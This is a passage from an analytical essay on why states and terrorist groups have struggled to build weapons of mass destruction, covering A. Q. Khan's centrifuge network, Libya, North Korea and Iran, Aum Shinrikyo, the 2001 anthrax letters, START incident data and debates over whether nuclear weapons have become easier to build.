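The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan stole plans for centrifuges from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. Khan later became a supplier himself. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a network of scientists, engineers and middlemen across Asia, Africa and Europe that spent years selling bomb designs and equipment to North Korea, Iran, Libya and perhaps others. Kroenig regards these sales as Pakistani policy because heads of state and army chiefs supported them. Montgomery says that Khan worked with little or no oversight, which could be true even if the government approved of the sales.

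Montgomery chose the Khan network as a test because, if access to technology ever speeds up a weapons programme, it should have done so there. He concludes that it slowed the buyers down, starting with Pakistan. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and his plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also didn't explain the designers' choices, so when a material or machine wasn't available in Pakistan, engineers had to depart from the plans without knowing which changes would matter.

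When Pakistan switched from the simpler centrifuge it had planned to Khan's, it had to revise all its enrichment plans. It also depended on foreign suppliers for much of what its own industry could not make, and competition between the uranium and plutonium sides hurt the programme further. Kemp estimates that the design took six years to complete, three times his average for countries that developed a simple centrifuge on their own. But Khan's centrifuge was harder to develop and would have taken longer whoever had designed it.

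Khan's customers inherited these difficulties. Some of the equipment they received was used or broken, and nobody had checked its quality. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an obvious interest in playing down what he had given them, but Libya's later history suggests he was right at least about Libya. Buyers with so little experience are also easy to cheat. Dennis points out that Khan could have sold them slightly defective goods, and that a foreign intelligence service could have sabotaged the equipment.

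The customers' machines used the same parts, so anyone who learned to recognise one country's purchases could look for the same signs elsewhere. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya. By 2003 they had infiltrated his network well enough to track a shipment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was intercepted on its way to Libya. In Montgomery's account, they let the network operate until it seemed dangerous and then closed it. Its exposure revealed parts of the customers' programmes as well as Pakistan's. Saboteurs used this knowledge against Iran, most famously in the Stuxnet computer worm, and exporting countries tightened their controls.

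A buyer that makes nothing itself has no defence against this sort of exposure. But by Kroenig's dating, Pakistan's transfers to other countries began in 1987, so before the network was exposed it had about fifteen years to deliver equipment and teach people to use it.

### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi's government had tried and failed for decades to build a bomb before it became Khan's customer. Braut-Hegghammer writes in War on the Rocks that the programme spent enormous sums on equipment and came hardly any closer to a weapon. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s and produced nothing.

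She traces the failure to the Libyan state. Saddam Hussein weakened Iraq's institutions by splitting them into rival agencies, but Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's during what he called a Cultural Revolution in the 1970s. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of her research from a centre at Stanford University, says Gaddafi's attempt to create a "stateless state" was particularly damaging. Iraq's programme was badly organised but could still be reorganised. Libya had few institutions that could plan a complicated project or check whether it was working.

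Libya also had too few scientists. Many often missed work, and the regime could not simply dismiss them because it had no replacements. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. When Libya and Egypt fought in 1977, some of the Egyptians went on strike and apparently won better conditions.

Like the staff, the equipment was of little use. Even the telephones and photocopiers did not work. Expensive laboratory instruments broke, and nobody knew how to repair them. Technicians left others in their packaging because they feared that Libya's unsteady electricity supply would ruin them. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor, but the Libyans could not filter its cooling water, so sand clogged the pipes. Few of these problems involved nuclear secrets. Libya lacked the most basic absorptive capacity, including steady electricity and people who could make repairs, and a better centrifuge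 design would not have provided either.

Khan then offered to supply nearly everything at once. Kroenig dates Pakistan's help from 1997 and says it covered a weapon design and the technology for producing fissile material. Dennis describes the offer as a turn-key system, which the buyer can supposedly use as soon as it arrives, but he doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Gaddafi had already bought sophisticated conventional weapons that his armed forces could not operate. Even if Khan had delivered a complete weapons complex, Libya would have depended on him for the people to run it. Dennis asks whether Khan was going to open a branch of the Pakistani weapons complex in Libya. France had come closer to doing that for Israel by helping with construction and training, but France wanted the Israeli programme to succeed.

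Libya may not have wanted the bomb very badly. Montgomery thinks the programme may have been as much a bargaining chip as anything else. Anderson Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's book, writes that the government studied the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons in the late 1980s and 1990s, and that officials came to see them as a "passive deterrent unable to yield positive results". Libya still began buying from Khan in 1997, perhaps because Gaddafi did not share the officials' doubts, or because he wanted something valuable to trade away. Either way, Libya is not a clear example of a determined government that failed only because it lacked skill.

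On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks, Britain and the United States announced that Libya would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*, Libya also agreed to limit the range of its missiles, admit inspectors immediately and disclose its dealings with the nuclear black market. Gaddafi needed Western investment and markets, and his son Seif reportedly urged him to accept. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the negotiations, stresses that no deal was possible until Washington stopped trying to overthrow Gaddafi.

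Libya kept the bargain. It signed an agreement giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider rights of inspection. Within a year, according to *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004), Libya had let international officials visit ten previously undeclared nuclear sites and remove or destroy all the key components. The paper called this a model for changing a regime's behaviour without changing the regime.

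Libya stopped being a model for disarmament after 2011, when Western governments bombed it during an uprising and Gaddafi was overthrown and killed. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* quotes Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, assuring listeners that Iran would not follow Libya's path. North Korea's state news agency said in 2016 that Saddam and Gaddafi had met their fate after giving up their nuclear programmes. A government that believes this will be harder to persuade to give up its programme, even if the programme is going badly.

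Libya's first six years with Khan are a short test of whether foreign help speeds a programme, since Pakistan took about that long to complete its own centrifuge design. But nothing in Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests that more time would have helped Libya much.

### North Korea makes its own

North Korea bought from the same network and did much better. It based its programme on a more advanced Pakistani centrifuge than the one Iran and Libya had started with, and moved quickly to manufacture the parts at home, probably by 2009. The network's weaknesses still affected it to some extent, because it placed a revealing order abroad before it could make everything itself. Montgomery thinks other governments could have used this intelligence to constrain the programme if they had handled it better.

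The imported technology had little to do with North Korea's first bomb. The device it tested in 2006 used plutonium, which comes from reactors and needs no centrifuges. Kroenig mentions the test soon after describing Pakistan's help, so a reader could easily conclude that the help led to the test. Montgomery argues more convincingly that Khan's network did not materially speed up the first test.

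It did give North Korea a second way of producing fissile material, and Montgomery accepts that this has no doubt enlarged the country's stockpile. It also made the programme harder to contain, because a government with centrifuges could keep working towards a bomb while the 1994 freeze kept its plutonium plants idle. Enrichment is also easier to hide. Analysts have probably located one secret enrichment site, at Kangson, but cannot be sure it is the only one.

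Of Khan's three main customers, North Korea probably needed his help least and gained most from it. It had already run its own plutonium plants for years when it turned to him, it had engineers who knew the nuclear industry, and self-reliance was its official state doctrine. This is consistent with Kroenig's figures, which show that industry has a larger effect than outside help.

### Slower than what?

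Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges through Khan's network a success for non-proliferation, because the buyers' difficulties and the exposure of their purchases slowed their programmes. Judging this claim requires guessing what each country would have done without Khan.

It is fairly clear that Khan did little to slow Libya's programme, because Libya's own centrifuge work had produced nothing in a decade. His network probably helped to end the programme by exposing it, which is a real success but different from slowing it. Pakistan might have enriched uranium sooner with the simple machine it abandoned, or it might have run into the same industrial and political problems.

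Iran is the hardest case. It realised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed, but could not test a machine with a new design until 2009, more than twenty years after Pakistan's transfers began. Kemp's average suggests that Iran might have moved faster if it had started with a simple machine of its own, but that average comes from countries that were able to develop a centrifuge alone. Montgomery himself notes that the states that ask for help are often the ones least able to use it. These states would be slow even without a supplier, so the help cannot explain all of their slowness. Kroenig's comparison, on the other hand, may overstate the benefit of help, because the most generous suppliers chose recipients with strong reasons to succeed.

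The verdict on Iran also depends on whether progress means finished weapons or the ability to enrich uranium. Kroenig cited a 2007 American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce a nuclear weapon as early as 2009, and attributed this largely to Pakistani help with enrichment. Iran still has no bomb, which is a delay of twenty years if only finished weapons count, but it did acquire the ability to enrich uranium. Braun and Chyba warn in *Proliferation Rings* that a state can remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while keeping the ability to build weapons quickly, and they thought Iran was probably doing this. They worried most that developing countries with nuclear programmes would sell each other what they had learned. In 2016 Braut-Hegghammer described Iran as a strong state with an advanced nuclear infrastructure, much more likely than Saudi Arabia to get the bomb.

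*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery 2005) recommends breaking up nuclear supply networks by concentrating on the supplier at the centre, in this case Pakistan, because the buyers lacked tacit knowledge. According to the article, Iran, North Korea and Libya had not significantly shortened their development times by then, so it was reasonable to think that they still depended on that supplier. Later events partly tested the recommendation. Closing the network deprived Libya of its only realistic source of a weapon. But North Korea was probably making its own centrifuges within about six years of the network's exposure, and by then there was no supplier left to shut down.

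## Why have terrorist groups mostly failed to build such weapons?

Libya failed to build a nuclear bomb despite having oil money and a willing supplier, and terrorist groups rarely have either. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, had more resources than most. By 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It could spend millions of dollars on weapons, and its leaders included a medical doctor and a scientist with doctoral work in virology.

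Aum Shinrikyo's founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should start it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

Between 1990 and 1993, Aum repeatedly tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice the first attacks. Members also used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. They released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, hoping to kill the judges in a case against the sect, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The judges survived, but the two attacks killed 22 people, including a victim who died in 2008, and made thousands ill.

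### What the prisoners remembered

Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused casualties, so apparently nobody had previously questioned the members in detail about the biological ones.

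The study is the best source available, but it rests on a few people's memories of events some twenty years earlier. Its acknowledgments describe one prisoner, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, as particularly helpful. Japan executed him, Asahara and eleven other members in 2018, so nobody can question them again. Bleek reaches similar conclusions, but he discloses that he worked on the early stages of the same project, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

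### One sect, two results

Asahara ran both programmes. They shared the same money, need for secrecy and risk from the police, so none of these can easily explain why the chemical programme killed people and the biological one did not. Skill is a better explanation. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist with little practical experience of bacteria. Danzig said at the study's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The large state programmes took years to build up this tacit knowledge. The sect's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a graduate degree in chemistry, and Danzig thought that somebody with the right training could largely follow written instructions for a chemical weapon. Aum could also buy more of what it needed for the chemical work on the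 open market.

Danzig's remark about instructions makes Aum's chemical weapons work sound easier than it was. Aum had a trained chemist, a large budget and several years, and it killed far fewer people than it wanted to. The comparison between its chemical and biological programs is also imperfect. Aum increasingly turned to chemical weapons as a substitute for its failed biological ones, so the chemists may have benefited from having their leader's full attention at the end.

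The sect's organisation hurt both programmes. About a dozen members of the inner circle planned the attacks and carried them out, even driving the trucks themselves. This kept the secret among people who had already committed serious crimes together and could hardly leave. But they competed for Asahara's favour, and Global Security Newswire reports that they often exaggerated the progress of their own projects. Saddam Hussein's nuclear scientists had misled him in much the same way. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were making, so they were unlikely to notice a problem or know whom to tell.

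Asahara's enthusiasms also hindered the biological work. While it was going badly, his followers were also interested in plasma guns and giant space mirrors. Several went to an archive in Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's ideas about machines that could cause earthquakes, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear weapon. Bleek thinks this bungling contributed as much to the failure of the biological programme as the inherent difficulty of the task did. He also thinks the sect faced so many separate obstacles that overcoming one or two would not have been enough.

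Police pressure disrupted Aum's weapons work even when the police did not know about it. In the autumn of 1990, officers arrested three of the sect's leaders for a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. People hiding a weapons programme cannot easily tell a routine arrest from the start of a raid, and Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

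The same police force missed an excellent chance to stop the sect in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Danzig's team called the pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax". Pressure had delayed the sect in 1990, but when the police finally closed in, Aum responded in 1995 with its deadliest attack, on the subway, partly to disrupt the investigation.

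### The wider record

Researchers have often generalised from Aum because they had little other evidence. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) criticised the field's reliance on a handful of prominent cases and introduced a database of incidents to address it. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has since extended the database. It covers attempts by non-state groups and individuals, mostly with political or religious motives, to acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The table gives the main figures from *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025).

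| 1990 to 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded events, including plots that never became attacks | 593 | |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 48% of events |
| Attacks with a chemical agent | about 237 | 83.5% of attacks |
| Attacks with a biological agent, including toxins | 28 | 10% of attacks |
| Attacks with known deaths from the agent | 65 | 23% of attacks |
| Attacks with apparent injuries from the agent | 159 | 56% of attacks |
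| Known deaths | 546 | |
| Known injuries | at least 5,845 | |

Of 284 attacks, 65 (23%) killed at least one person, though Binder's summary gives the share as 31.3%. The true share may be higher than 23% because there is too little public information to count the deaths in 28 attacks.

The summary has no separate count of mass-casualty attacks, but with 546 known deaths in total, at most five of these attacks can have killed a hundred people or more, and possibly none did. The average is fewer than two deaths per attack. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb in Oklahoma City, a month after the subway attack, killed 168 people, more than seven times as many as Aum's two sarin attacks together.

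About 3% of the recorded events involved attempts to acquire nuclear material, and the last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison that is made by a living thing and cannot spread from person to person.

At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. Al-Qaeda in Iraq was behind a surge in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, was behind another from 2014 to 2017. Large insurgent groups often have more resources and more stable places to work than terrorist cells, so in these respects they are closer to a weak state. Binder finds that their use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past forty years, but sees very little sign of significant biological work. Aum's case showed the same gap between chemical and biological weapons, though these groups had nothing to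 do with Asahara or his odd ideas.

Binder also concludes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. That is plausible, but START's education data cannot establish it. A companion database lists 541 individuals who sought or used these materials for political or criminal reasons, and the education of 393 is unknown. Of the other 148, 54 had at least some postgraduate education. Newspapers may be more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one. A postgraduate degree in the wrong subject is also of little use, as Endo's difficulties suggest.

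Killing several people takes much less skill. The companion database includes twelve individuals whose attacks each killed at least five people, 203 in all. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A separate START database of 71 criminal incidents, mostly since 2014, records at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, some of which the perpetrators never intended. Unskilled people can therefore be dangerous with poisons, but hardly anyone, skilled or not, has killed on the scale that Aum wanted.

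The database has gaps because it relies entirely on public sources. The United States probably features prominently in it partly because American courts publish so much. Nearly all of the Chinese events come from 1998, when the government reported 22 by one group. Failed plots in more secretive countries may be missing, which would make attempts look rarer and more successful than they are.

### The anthrax letters

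In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. He was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for many years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Investigators traced the anthrax to a single batch he had created and maintained, according to Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010).

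No court tested this account, because Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, as The Black Vault's *Amerithrax Investigation* recounts. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The government replied that its case had never depended on the science alone.

If the official account is right, Ivins was almost the reverse of Aum. He had no followers, fortune or properties, but he had the experience that Endo lacked, and the Army had already provided the laboratory and the material, so he did not have to build an organisation, recruit specialists or hide a factory. The attacks are therefore poor evidence of what novices could do and are better understood as a government's failure to control its own capability. START's data suggest the same pattern, since sophisticated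 biological work by non-state actors is extremely rare and Binder finds it only in criminal cases involving insiders.

The anthrax letters do not show how many people an insider could have killed, because the sender seems not to have been trying to kill as many as possible. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and others stated that they contained anthrax.

### What can so few attempts show?

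The Aum attacks alarmed many people in Washington. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared happened in that time, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of this kind.

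The record of failure is weak evidence that a large-scale biological attack is nearly impossible. If each of the 28 biological attacks in START's data had a 10% chance of killing on a large scale, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 28 would fail (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the attacks as equal and independent attempts, and few of them were serious. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make anthrax or an airborne biological weapon and release it, Aum's and the 2001 letters. If the sender of the letters was not trying to kill many people, only Aum's remains, and one failure is consistent with almost any chance of success.

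The record can also change quickly. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001), published in the summer of 2001, described Aum as the only group that had tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. Aum's biological programme had killed no one, but within months of the article, one person with a relevant job had killed five people with anthrax.

A low number of attempts also doesn't show whether people lack the ability or the desire. Many people have professional training in microbiology, but almost none of them have tried to kill anyone with it, so intent seems to be much rarer than ability in this group. People who do want to cause a massacre may lack the ability, but they can also choose simpler weapons. START knows of 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, a cell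 directed by Islamic State dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell went back to chemicals, and the police stopped it.

Those 32 are about a tenth of the 309 recorded events that never became attacks. Some of the others might have succeeded if nobody had intervened, so police work deserves part of the credit that people sometimes give to technical difficulty. Difficulty also affects whether groups want these weapons. After his biological attacks repeatedly failed, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If other groups have seen Aum's results and decided not to try, they will not appear in any database.

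Danzig and his co-authors compare the situation to Russian roulette, in a passage quoted in the announcement of their study by its publisher, the think tank CNAS (2011). Most extremist groups turn out to be harmless, like empty chambers in a gun, but some chambers are loaded. We can't tell from the data how many are loaded, but the comparison does show why it is dangerous to judge a persistent group by its failures so far. At the end of 1993, Aum had spent almost four years on chemical and biological weapons without killing anyone with them, and six months later it attacked Matsumoto.

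## Is the difficulty overstated?

Aum Shinrikyo and Libya were poor candidates for building anything complicated, and their failures may reflect their own shortcomings more than the difficulty of the weapons. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, goes much further for nuclear weapons. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the State Department, argues that nearly every state could now enrich uranium without foreign help or export-controlled goods. If so, most countries lack the bomb because they do not want it enough.

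### A machine that stood still

The argument concerns the gas centrifuge, whose plans Khan stole and later sold. The basic version dates from the 1960s and can still make material for a bomb. When Washington designed its export policies in the 1950s, a country needed the most advanced tools to do this kind of work. Industry has improved enormously since then, but the basic machine has not had to change, so countries that could not have built one in 1960 can now. Kemp says in a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News about the paper that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

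He studied how twenty countries developed centrifuges and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran. Fourteen countries got their centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and he thinks "many or most of today's developing countries" could arguably find the same resources. Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, finds the case largely convincing. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins cites the same paper as showing that thirteen of the twenty had no outside help and several of the others could have managed alone.

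Kemp also draws on studies that the American and British governments once kept secret. One of the American studies, by Union Carbide, grouped countries by how industrialized they were. According to the National Security Archive, Union Carbide estimated that highly industrialized countries such as Germany or Sweden would need about five years to start making highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. Countries with limited industry, such as Israel or Brazil, would need about six and a half years to reach nuclear weapons by the same route. These were forecasts, but they suggest that the analysts did not expect weaker industry to delay a country by much more than a year or two.

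Kemp estimates that in practice a simple home-grown centrifuge took about two years, while Pakistan's stolen design took six. These estimates also raise a doubt about export controls, because a government that cannot get a sophisticated foreign design may settle for a crude one of its own and might finish sooner. Kemp would still keep the controls, and Nextgov reports that he thinks they are useful against more advanced centrifuges and other ways of making fissile material.

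The two-year average needs careful interpretation. It covers the development of a machine, not the construction of a plant with many of them, which probably explains why Union Carbide's forecasts are so much longer. If Jenkins is right that all twenty countries have built enrichment facilities, the average also leaves out any country that struggled for years and gave up. The successful countries were not all poor. The interview gives Italy and Sweden as examples, which had excellent engineers to choose from, even if their centrifuge teams were small.

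*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the countries that have worried other governments most. It argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own, so they bought what they needed abroad, often illegally. The purchases happened, but they are weak evidence that the countries couldn't build centrifuges. A government in a hurry may buy centrifuges it could make itself, especially if the seller promises a better machine, and North Korea was probably making its own within a few years of its supplier's exposure. If Kemp is right, some of these governments simply made a bad decision when they chose to buy.

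### Countries that stopped

If he is right, dozens of governments could have enriched uranium for a bomb and chose not to. The fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons would then be little evidence that the weapons are hard to build, because it would mainly reflect how few governments badly wanted them and were in a position to go through with it.

Most countries that developed centrifuges never built a bomb, and Kemp told MIT News that they seem content to have the ability in case they need it one day. They trade with the United States, and many rely on it for protection, so they would lose a great deal by building a bomb and, without a serious enemy, gain little. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

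*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), which opens with the admiral's remark, is a longer version of their 2014 theory of which states decide to build the bomb. In the book, a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing if the added security is worth more to it than the programme costs. Its opportunity depends on its enemies, who will weigh attacking the programme against living beside a new nuclear power. If an attack looks like the better option, the programme will probably end in an air strike or in a prudent decision to stop.

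Allies affect both a state's desire for a nuclear bomb and its ability to build one without being attacked. A protector that reliably covers all of a state's security needs removes its reason to build a bomb. But protection also makes attacking the state more dangerous, so a state with a half-reliable protector may still want the bomb and be safe enough to build it. A protector can also threaten to leave if the state pursues the bomb. That threat works on an ally too weak to stand alone, such as Taiwan, which gave up its nuclear ambitions under American pressure, but it failed with Israel.

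This theory explains a good deal without reference to engineering. More than a dozen countries had nuclear programmes with a military side and never built a weapon, and Debs and Monteiro argue that many of them either became safer or feared an attack. They also report that no weak state, however much it needed the bomb, has ever acquired it without a nuclear-armed protector. Prevention could plausibly explain this, but militarily weak countries also tend to have poor industry and badly run ministries, so Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer would expect the same pattern.

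The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record also suggests restraint. In 2014, Jenkins counted only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. He wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. His count must leave out North Korea, which began secret enrichment work while a member and announced its withdrawal in 2003, so the treaty's record is a little worse than he suggests. It is still impressive for an agreement that almost every country has signed.

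The treaty may not have caused the restraint. Debs and Monteiro point out that six of today's nuclear states had the bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970, and that four countries, including South Africa, built one afterwards in spite of it. They think the superpowers pushed for the treaty largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. On that view, the treaty records what powerful states had already decided to enforce, and a country that signed may have had little choice. But this matters little for Kemp's argument, because something other than engineering stopped a government whether it was content without the bomb or gave in to an ally.

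### Sanctions, sabotage and bombs

Sanctions are difficult to assess because the threat of them leaves little trace when it works. If a government gives up its plans because it fears sanctions, nobody has to impose them, so the governments under sanctions are the ones the threat failed to deter.

Iraq after the Gulf War is a better case than most, because outside pressure lasted for years and the people who knew the work had survived. According to exportcontrols.info, the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, although only a few hundred of them would have been essential. It thought Iraq could make enough fissile material for a bomb in five to seven years if sanctions and inspections both ended. Iraq had not revived the programme when American forces invaded ten years later. Hymans would reply that the programme had been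 collapsing anyway, but the CIA evidently believed that sanctions and inspectors were holding it back.

Sabotage and air strikes have a more mixed record. The Stuxnet worm broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant at the time, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq probably made Saddam more determined. Its 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor was more successful, and Syria does not seem to have tried again. A single raid can do lasting damage to a programme that depends on one large building, but centrifuge plants can be small and easy to hide, which is why Kemp thinks detecting a secret one is enormously difficult.

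### Iran

Iran's project is more than forty years old by Hymans's dating, and it has run into nearly every obstacle scholars have proposed. Khan supplied a poor centrifuge, the project was badly managed according to Hymans, and Iran's rulers may have held back on purpose. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment until the deal collapsed, and Iran has always denied that it wants a bomb.

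By June 2025, Iran had several working enrichment plants and a stockpile of uranium that IAEA inspectors had measured as close to weapons grade. Difficulty in enriching uranium therefore does not explain why it had no bomb. Iran had done the part of the job that Kemp considers easy, although this took far longer than his two-year average, and had not taken the last steps. It may have lacked the ability, but it is at least as likely that its leaders wanted to stay close to a weapon without provoking a war.

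Israel began bombing Iran anyway on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew of, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters story. Iran had declared one further plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA the day before the attack, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heavy fighting died down in April, but as of mid-November negotiations over Iran's nuclear work had never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

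Before the first strikes, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. They have since visited the power station at Bushehr, but Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's 13 November report published with an introduction by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes one attempt to restore access. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void ten weeks later. The agency now says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Tabnak adds, fairly, that this does not prove Iran has diverted any.

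In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026)). Iran's ambassador in Vienna blamed the loss of monitoring on the attacks and refused to give details of sites to an agency that would not condemn the bombing of them (Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors away, according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), a hostile Iranian account. In early December Iran also repeated its claim that the UN resolution behind the 2015 agreement had expired, along with every duty under it (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026)).

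Iran therefore has no known nuclear weapon, and outsiders know much less than they did in early 2025 about how far it is from one. The attacks certainly delayed it, but perhaps by less than one would expect from the damage. Iran Watch thinks some centrifuges that were idle during the 2025 strikes may be salvageable. Inspectors had also been unable to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021, so Iran had four years in which it could have set centrifuges aside for secret sites.

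Attacks also encourage a government to hide its nuclear work. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says Iran built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). He has an interest in blaming Iran's enemies, but the explanation is believable. In 2016 Debs and Monteiro thought it highly improbable that a state facing a credible threat of attack could build a bomb before anyone noticed, partly because of modern inspections, most of which have now stopped in Iran.

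### Who tries, and who fails

Researchers can count failures only among the states that tried. In a hypothetical group of fifty countries, forty are well run and would each have a 90% chance of building a bomb, while the other ten are badly run and would each have a 30% chance. If all fifty tried, about 39 would succeed, or 78%. But if most of the well-run countries had a reliable ally, so that only two of them tried along with all ten of the badly run ones, about five of the twelve would succeed, or 40%. Somebody who saw only those twelve programmes might conclude that nuclear weapons are very hard to build, although the task is the same in both cases.

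The real world has probably moved in this direction since 1970. Most rich industrial countries have had American protection, a firm commitment to the treaty, or no dangerous enemy, while the personalist rulers whom Way and Weeks describe have kept trying to get nuclear weapons. Their record is good evidence about similar governments but weak evidence about Japan or Germany.

Even among those that tried, the word "failure" covers very different endings. Hymans lists six projects since 1970 that ended without a bomb.

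| Country | What seems to have ended the project | Evidence that the bomb is hard to build? |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | Little skill or industry, then a deal with Britain and the United States | Yes, for a state with hardly any working institutions |
| Yugoslavia | Poor organisation and the loss of scientists to the West | Yes, though better pay abroad may explain part of the loss |
| Iraq | Mismanagement, then the war of 1991 | Disputed |
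| Syria | Israel's attack on its reactor in 2007 | Little |
| South Korea | American pressure and protection | Little |
| Brazil | Improved security and no strong need for a bomb | Little |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Hymans would say that leaders often lose interest because a project is going badly, and Brazil's admiral might have felt less relaxed about a bomb that was nearly ready. But on this reading, the bad record since 1970 includes only two or three clear cases of a country failing because the work was too hard. Kemp, quoted by MIT News, similarly names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as the countries whose own institutions held them back.

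South Africa is the closest thing to a fair test of whether the bomb became much harder to build after 1970. It had capable institutions and wanted the bomb, and nobody stopped it. By Hymans's dating, it took five years, about as long as Britain and France. A single country cannot settle the question, but South Africa's record is what Kemp would predict and counts against a large increase in difficulty.

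The same problem can also make the task look easier than it is. Many governments that never tried may have sensibly decided it was beyond them, and their inability would then look like a lack of interest. The countries in Kemp's history chose to work on centrifuges, presumably because somebody there thought it could be done. Their success suggests that similar countries could succeed, but nobody knows whether a poor country with no nuclear industry and unreliable electricity could do the same.

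### Beyond the centrifuge

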